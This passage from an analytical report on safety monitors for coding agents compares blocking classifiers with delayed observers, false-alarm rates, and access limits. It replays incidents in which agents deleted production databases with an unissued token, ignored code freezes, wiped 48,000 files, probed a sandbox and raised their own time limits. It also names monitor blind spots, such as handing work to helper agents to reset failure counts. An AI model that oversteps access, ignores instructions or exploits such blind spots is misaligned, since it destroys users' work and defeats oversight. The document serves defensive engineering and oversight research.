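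*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes a review that only records an objection from a gate that can change what runs next. OpenAI's monitor for its long-running model falls between Wink and a full gate because it can pause the session and let the user decide whether to continue.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a slower system that covers much of the company's internal training and testing. Simple detectors constantly inspect the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which read the full sequence of actions. OpenAI aims for an alert within 30 minutes of the first sign of trouble. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring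 adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

An alert within 30 minutes could stop a slow break-in, such as the one in which OpenAI's long-running model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox. It would have come too late to stop a script that deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. A sensible design uses a blocking check for the few actions that can do lasting damage immediately and an observer for trouble that builds up slowly.

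The best evidence that blocking reduces harm in real use comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in promoting the product it evaluated. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares sessions in which a classifier checked the agent's actions with sessions in which the user approved them. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 2.4% of those with the classifier contained serious harm the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 6.3% of those with manual approval. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their tasks may explain part of the gap. One of the blocked actions it describes fits the escalation pattern well: after an upload to an internal drive failed, the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site.

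### How much of the run the monitor should see

Anthropic's classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but Anthropic removes the agent's own text and the results of the calls. The agent therefore cannot use that text to get an action approved, and instructions hidden in a web page do not reach the classifier. When Anthropic tried including the removed text, the classifier did worse on real examples of overeager behaviour.

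Dhodapkar and Pishori found something similar in a small test. A language model that judged each action separately flagged 52.6% of the runs that ended in a violation and 38.2% of the safe ones. When they also showed it the three previous actions, it flagged 57.9% and 47.1%. With only 72 test runs, these differences may be noise, but the extra context didn't make the model much better at distinguishing violating runs from safe ones.

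But removing the results also hides the obstacle that came before an escalation. The classifier can see that an agent reran a command with an option that skips a safety check, but not that the check had failed. The harness could count failures from programs' exit codes and give the classifier that number in place of the results, since a number cannot contain a persuasive argument or a hidden instruction.

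### How many alerts would be real

Harmful escalation is probably rare, which makes even an accurate monitor hard to use. Suppose 10 of 100,000 runs are harmful, and a monitor detects 90% of harmful runs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It would flag about 1,000 harmless runs along with 9 harmful ones.

true alerts = 10 × 0.90 = 9

false alerts = 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000

share of alerts that are real = 9 ÷ 1,009 ≈ 0.9%

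Reading the alerts at five minutes each would take about 84 hours and would find nine of the ten harmful runs. For half of the alerts to be for harmful runs, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one harmless run in 11,000.

People who read a long series of false alarms also stop paying attention. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding work with an agent and replaced one of the agent's permission requests with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. They had little to lose in a test environment, so developers might be more careful with their own systems, but their refusal rate would probably still fall over a session.

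A low false-alarm rate per action can become a high rate per run. Anthropic's classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. If errors were independent and a run contained 100 checked calls, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰, or about 33%. Anthropic keeps this tolerable by telling the agent why each call was refused, so that it can try a safer method. The harness calls in a person only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. Those limits also provide a simple whole-run signal, because an agent that keeps proposing blocked actions may be trying to get past the classifier.

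### Checking only irreversible actions

A team can reduce false alarms by checking fewer runs. Suppose, again as an illustration, that 2,000 of the 100,000 runs include an irreversible action, and that all 10 harmful runs are among them. If the monitor checks only those 2,000 and its accuracy stays the same, it produces 9 true alerts and about 20 false ones, so nearly a third of its alerts are real.

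Its accuracy may fall, however, because harmless deletions look more suspicious than harmless edits. A false-alarm rate of 5% among these runs would produce about 100 false alerts, and only one alert in 12 would be real. That is still about nine times better than checking everything.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at OpenAI that narrows the checks in a similar way. The coding agent works freely inside a sandbox, and a second model reviews only requests to act outside it. In the paper's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, the second model reviewed 720, each of which would have interrupted the user under manual approval. It refused seven. The agent found a safer method after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

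A narrow check can't catch harm outside its scope. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that their reviewer never sees harm inside the sandbox. Anthropic lets agents edit project files without a check, reasoning that developers can review the edits in the project's version history. That reasoning fails if the agent overwrites work that nobody has saved there or damages the history itself.

A list of irreversible actions also has to include commands that don't look destructive, like the comparison of database structures that wiped 22 tables. If the damage in two of the illustration's ten harmful runs came from commands missing from the list, the monitor would detect only about seven of the ten. Sending data to an outsider also belongs on the list, since nobody can take the data back.

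### Measuring the detection rate

These examples assume a 90% detection rate, but a real detection rate is difficult to measure when harm is rare. In Jarmak's example, 20 of 1,000 items are defective. A random sample of 100 would contain about two defects, so missing one would cut the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. At the rate of harm assumed above, 10,000 runs would contain only one harmful example.

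Developers therefore collect or invent harmful cases. Anthropic gathered 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and its classifier missed 17% of them. With so few examples, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not given it permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Trębacz and colleagues used invented cases instead, and their reviewer refused 90.3% of the overeager actions.

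Scenarios designed to tempt agents can supply many more examples. In *SNARE*, agents overstepped in 19.51% of 10,000 runs, and the most prone combination of agent and model did so nearly 12 times as often as the least prone. These runs are useful for measuring what a monitor misses, but they would greatly overstate the share of its alerts that would be real in ordinary work, where harm is far rarer.

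OpenAI tested its monitor by replaying situations in which its long-running model had misbehaved. It reports, without figures, that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions and that those they missed were all of low severity. In one missed case, the agent's commands had stopped responding, and it tried to kill every process it had permission to kill on that machine, but the attempt timed out. A reviewer who grades severity by what the agent tried to do rather than by what happened would probably rate this case higher.

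A high score also means little without a comparison to a simple rule. The monitor in *SafetyDrift* detected 94.7% of violations in its test runs and wrongly flagged 11.8% of safe ones. But 180 of the 200 runs on communication and data-handling tasks ended in a violation, compared with 6 of the 157 on other tasks. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling run, without reading the agent's actions, would have caught 97% of the violations and wrongly flagged 12% of the safe runs. Many of the violations are also doubtful, because Dhodapkar and Pishori's labels depend on which tools the agent used. An agent that read sensitive data and then sent an email could count as leaking the data even if it had removed everything sensitive first.

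## Testing the monitor against the documented cases

Detection rates measured on invented scenarios are little help in judging whether a monitor would have stopped a particular incident. A reviewer has to replay the run and apply the monitor's rule at each step. In replays of five documented cases, the illustrative rule would probably have prevented the losses at PocketOS and Replit, but only because it can hold an action until a person approves it. It would have missed the AI Scientist's edit to its time limit, and it would have missed the deletion of 48,000 files unless the monitor had checked where the folder links led. The result for the eight-hour session in issue #6787 depends on unpublished details.

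### Keeping the replay fair

A reviewer who already knows that an agent deleted a database with a borrowed token can easily write a rule about borrowed tokens, so the reviewer should write the rule before reading the case. The illustrative rule fails this condition because it was written after all five incidents, and its credential check closely matches what happened at PocketOS. The rule could catch that case as intended and still miss the next one. A team could test a rule more fairly by writing it from older incidents and trying it on newer ones.

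The replay must also withhold anything that happened after the call the monitor is judging. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of the agent OpenClaw, describes logs that make this possible. OpenClaw records each tool call with its inputs, then records the output in a separate entry with a time and an error marker. A reviewer can show the monitor the call, record its verdict, and only then reveal the result. In the PocketOS case, the replay would show the monitor a request to delete a volume, but not that the volume held the production database.

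The same rule then has to be tested on harmless work. When Nanda and colleagues ran their monitor at Meta on 711 ordinary runs without letting it intervene, it raised about 719 flags, or about one per run. Many of those flags probably marked real but minor problems, so this isn't a false-alarm rate, but it shows how often a monitor can flag ordinary work. Without a similar count for the illustrative rule, we can't tell how many interruptions it would have caused for each harmful action it caught.

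None of the five cases has a complete public log. Where part of a log is missing, the reviewer should state their guess about what happened and check whether a different guess would change the verdict.

### How late a warning arrives

Suppose an asynchronous observer reads the run every k steps, each step takes s seconds, and the observer needs L seconds to reach a verdict. A warning sign can appear at any point between two readings, so on average it waits for half the interval:

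average delay ≈ (k ÷ 2) × s + L

longest delay ≈ k × s + L

In one of Meta's experiments, k was 5, but Nanda and colleagues don't report s or L. If we assume 12 seconds per step and 10 seconds per verdict, the average delay is 2.5 × 12 + 10 = 40 seconds and the longest is 70 seconds.

The table shows how much harm an agent would have done in 40 seconds if the warning sign had appeared just as the harm began and the harm had continued at a steady rate.

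| Incident | Duration of the harm | Harm done in the first 40 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | 9 seconds | All of it |
| Deletion of 48,000 files | 103 seconds | 39%, or about 21,600 of the 55,550 deleted files |
| Issue #6787 | 8 hours | 0.14%, or about 5 of the 3,421 deleted lines |

More frequent reading would not have saved PocketOS's database. With a reading after every step, the average delay would still be 16 seconds. Stopping the agent after Railway had received the request would not have helped either, because Railway carried out such deletions immediately.

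For the 48,000 files, even 39% is too optimistic. The agent deleted them with a single script, which counts as one step. The harness at Meta passes on its monitor's advice only after an action has finished, and by then the script would have deleted everything. Interrupting it would have required a separate program to watch the disk and stop the script when unexpected files began to disappear. At about 540 files a second, the script would still have deleted about 2,700 if that program took five seconds to react.

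The most important interval is the one between the first warning sign and the harmful action, but nobody has published it for PocketOS. Suppose the agent took three steps, or 36 seconds, from starting its search for a token to sending the request. The monitor's delay is equally likely to fall anywhere between 10 and 70 seconds, so a warning would arrive before the request in (36 − 10) ÷ 60, or about 43%, of such runs. Someone would then have at most 26 seconds to read it and stop the agent.

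### Where the rule would have fired

| Incident | First action the rule would flag | Time left before the harm | Would a warning have been enough? | Main guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist's time limit | None | About two hours | Yes, if anything had triggered one | Whether the missing file or prompt stated a limit |
| Replit | Hold on the first change during a freeze | Unknown, perhaps days | No | Which command emptied the database |
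| PocketOS | Hold on the first use of the token | Possibly none | No | How many errors came before the search |
| 48,000 files | None | None once the script was running | No | What the script's text revealed |
| Issue #6787 | Perhaps a hold on the first deletion of unsaved code | Up to eight hours | Probably, if someone read it | The order of the edits, and what the user had saved |

PocketOS gives the clearest result. Nobody had issued the Railway token for the staging task, so the rule would have held its first use. The monitor would not have needed information about what the token could do, which Crane also lacked. The command that Crane published contains the token, so the harness could have compared the token with a list of approved credentials. If the agent had hidden the token inside a script, the harness would have had to read the script as well.

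The deletion request also needed the volume's identifier, and Crane does not explain where the agent got it. If the agent used the token to look up the identifier, the rule would have paused that harmless query first. If the identifier was in a project file, the first use of the token was probably the deletion. A blocking check would have worked in both cases, but a warning at the moment of deletion would have been too late.

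The rule is less certain to have given an earlier warning. It warns about a wider search only after two failures in a row or three near-identical calls, and Crane mentions only one credential mismatch. If the agent began looking for tokens right after that error, the rule would have allowed the search.

In the Replit case, Lemkin's freeze, not a failure, would have triggered the rule. The agent reported that its database queries came back empty, but a query that returns nothing has still run successfully, so the failure count would have stayed at zero. The freeze covered every change made without permission, so a monitor with a copy of that instruction would have held the first such change the agent attempted. That would probably have been well before the deletion, since Lemkin complained that the agent had constantly ignored freezes.

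Lemkin had already noticed the breaches, so a warning would have told him nothing new. He had no way to enforce a freeze and needed a monitor that could block the agent's next change. The monitor would have had to block more than the database command in the agent's confession, because the database may already have been empty when the agent ran it. It would have needed to recognise any command that could write to the database, including one stored in the project under a short name like `db:push`.

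In ordinary use, such a monitor would have held work Lemkin had asked for, unless he updated it each time he lifted a freeze. He and the agent improved the app's main pages on the day of the deletion, so he must have wanted some changes.

### A deletion that looked like tidying up

According to InternetUA's Ukrainian news report *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer in the case of the 48,000 files told Claude Code to copy the files it needed, correct and test the copies, and leave the original working environment unchanged. Other accounts of the case mentioned no such limit. The deletion therefore broke a standing constraint, although the agent apparently didn't realise it.

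The illustrative rule would probably have allowed the script anyway. The agent was deleting a folder of copies in an area where it had permission to work. A monitor that mistook the folder links for ordinary folders would have rated the deletion as easy to reverse and found no conflict with the developer's instruction. The rule also counts failures, but the accounts describe only one difficulty before the deletion, an existing script that could not update the copy in place.

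If the monitor had checked where the folder's links led, the rule would have held the script before it deleted any files. But the rule does not include this check, and the idea for it came from the incident itself. A reviewer should recommend the check for future use but not count this case as a success for the monitor.

Holding every script that deletes a folder for the developer to review would have helped only if the developer could see that this script reached live files. Otherwise, "delete the old copy" would have sounded reasonable.

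### Eight hours of edits

In the session described in issue #6787, an agent debugging a program deleted 3,421 lines of working code. The harness could probably have counted two failures in a row quite early. If it had done so after an hour, and the agent deleted code at an even pace, about 3,000 of those lines would still have been in place.

The rule triggers only if, after two failures, the agent also does something that reaches further or is harder to undo than before. If the user had saved the program's earlier versions, every deletion was reversible and the rule might never have triggered during the eight hours. If the user had not saved them, the rule would have held the first deletion of unsaved code that came after two failures. The user's report that the session "compromised" 23 days of work makes it more likely that the code was unsaved, but the user may have meant something broader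 than lost code.

A new signal designed to catch this case would need testing on other debugging sessions, including successful ones, before anyone relied on it. For example, a warning when an agent deletes six times as much code as it writes would catch this session, in which the agent added only 555 lines and deleted about six times as many. But it could also flag harmless work, because developers ask agents to remove old code and a good repair can be shorter than the code it replaces.

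This case left more time for a warning to work than the other four. An observer could have told the user every half hour that no new test had passed and that the program was shrinking. The user would still have had to read the messages, and advice sent only to the agent might have had no effect.

### When nobody has stated a limit

The AI Scientist's edit would have passed every check in the rule. Even if it came after several time-outs, it was no riskier than the agent's ordinary edits. The released prompts contain no limit, so the monitor would have had no constraint to compare the edit with.

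A broader rule that flags any edit to a setting named in an error message would catch this edit, but it would also flag many harmless repairs in a system that gives the agent errors to fix. Developers would have to specify which of these edits they object to before a monitor could flag only those.

If the developers had added one sentence to the prompt saying that no experiment may run for more than two hours, the rule would have held the edit as a breach of a standing constraint. A warning would have worked just as well in this case. The edit could have no effect until the next experiment had run for two hours, so the developers would have had two hours to change the number back.

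### What a single session cannot show

A monitor that keeps no record between sessions treats every breach as the first, so it has no basis for doing more than repeating the instruction. Lemkin's agent had broken earlier freezes, and a record kept across sessions would have shown that repeating the instruction did not work. After the first breach, the harness could have removed the agent's permission to write to the database for the rest of the freeze.

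The record also has to follow the task when several agents share it. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* explains that OpenClaw can run a scheduled job in a session with its own file, and that an agent can hand work to helper agents. Depending on the settings, OpenClaw deletes its entry for a helper as soon as the helper finishes or keeps it for a limited time, 60 minutes by default. If an agent hits two permission errors and then hands the job to a helper, a monitor that keeps a separate count for the helper starts that count at zero, and the helper's search for a password looks like a new task.

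A longer record can also be misleading. The developer who lost 48,000 files had given Claude Code 11 repair tasks, and according to InternetUA the first ten went well. If a monitor had loosened its checks after each success, they would have been at their loosest when the agent ran the script. It is safer to tighten checks after a breach but not to loosen those on irreversible actions after a success.

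### The case for limiting access instead

Several people involved in these incidents concluded that the solution is to limit what an agent can access. The Stack reports that Masad told users Replit was separating development databases from production ones "to prevent this categorically". Crane argued that written instructions to an agent are "advisory, not enforcing" and that enforcement belongs in the systems the agent calls. He wanted tokens with narrower permissions, and he wanted destructive requests to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself.

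Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, the company Crane blamed, recommended much the same approach: "make the destructive thing slow" and make every action reversible. When Railway introduced a 48-hour delay for deletions by programs, it said in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) that an overeager agent now "can't wipe out data in a single round-trip". Crane and Railway agreed on the remedy despite disagreeing about who was at fault, which makes the recommendation somewhat more credible.

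The table applies four such limits to the five cases.

| Incident | Separate live and test data | Narrow credentials or permissions | Delayed deletion | Backups out of the agent's reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist's time limit | No effect | No effect; the agent had to edit the file | No effect | No effect |
| Replit | Would have protected the live data | Would have worked if the agent could not write to live data | Would have helped only if it covered dropped tables | Rollback restored the data |
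| PocketOS | Did not help; the token reached both | Would have prevented the deletion | Would have made it reversible | Copies at another site restored the data |
| 48,000 files | Did not help; the links connected them | Read-only access to the originals would have prevented it | Would have made it reversible | Would have limited the loss |
| Issue #6787 | No effect | No effect; the agent had to edit the code | Would have helped if it covered edits to code | Would have limited the loss |

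Any one of several access limits would have prevented or reversed the three worst deletions, without anyone having to notice a warning. Read-only access would have protected the 48,000 files particularly well, because the agent needed to read the originals to copy them but never needed to change them. A script with read-only access could have followed all 614 links without deleting any of the files they led to.

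The limit has to match the kind of deletion, though. Railway's delay on deleting whole volumes would not bring back dropped tables, which may be what Lemkin lost at Replit.

Delayed deletion can also work for ordinary files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes YoloFS, a file system that keeps snapshots and sets an agent's changes aside until the user accepts them. Agents using it corrected their own mistakes in eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, and the user could review the changes in all 11. On 112 routine tasks, it needed less input from the user than the ordinary setup, and the agents succeeded just as often. A developer who saw 55,550 deletions waiting for approval, when the old copy held only 7,332 files, would have had good reason to refuse them.

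In the blog post *Remediation*, Vanlightly makes the related argument that developers should plan for recovery from the start, because in both the Replit and Gemini CLI incidents the agent broke something and then could not repair it. If a monitor misses an incident, the user has only whatever recovery the system offers.

### When the agent needs the access it misuses

Access limits cannot protect something the agent has to change. The agent in issue #6787 needed permission to edit and delete code because that was its job. The AI Scientist had to rewrite the file in which it raised the time limit. Another developer gave a Claude Opus 5 agent access to a live database so that it could repair the structure, and lost 22 tables. A separate test database would have been safer, but someone eventually has to make the repair on the live one.

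*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that exceed the boundaries of their tasks, includes Progent in its comparisons. Progent enforced policies such as allowing an agent to delete only one named file. These policies could control which files the agent created, changed or deleted, but they could not prevent every unwanted edit inside a file the agent was allowed to change, such as an edit to code the user wanted to keep. Catching those edits requires comparing them with the user's request.

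The limits can also differ from what their owner believes. Crane thought PocketOS's token was for managing web addresses, and Lemkin had not realised that his app's development and production versions shared a database. Both would have said the access was already narrow. A credential check at PocketOS would have worked despite the mistake, because it depends on whether anyone issued the token for this task, not on how powerful the token is.

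Enforced limits can also fail. Crane cites a case from December 2025 in which a user told Cursor's agent not to run anything, and the agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team attributed this to a critical bug in Plan Mode, which was supposed to stop the agent from making changes until the user approved. Crane was arguing against Cursor, so a reviewer should check the original thread, but the example weakens Crane's argument that enforced limits are enough.

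In the statement quoted by Willison, Sottiaux said that most of the GPT-5.6 file deletions happened with neither a sandbox nor automatic review of the agent's actions, so the reports cannot show which of the two would have prevented more deletions.

Al Hasan and Biswas recommend using both and adjusting them to the task. An agent that only reads code needs few checks. For bug fixing and configuration, where most of the failures they reported occurred, they recommend narrow permissions, saved states to return to, and human approval for sensitive operations. They also want the agent to check the current state of a project before any large edit. In the eight-hour session, a saved state would have preserved the 3,421 lines, and a monitor could have alerted the user hours earlier that it was time to restore it.
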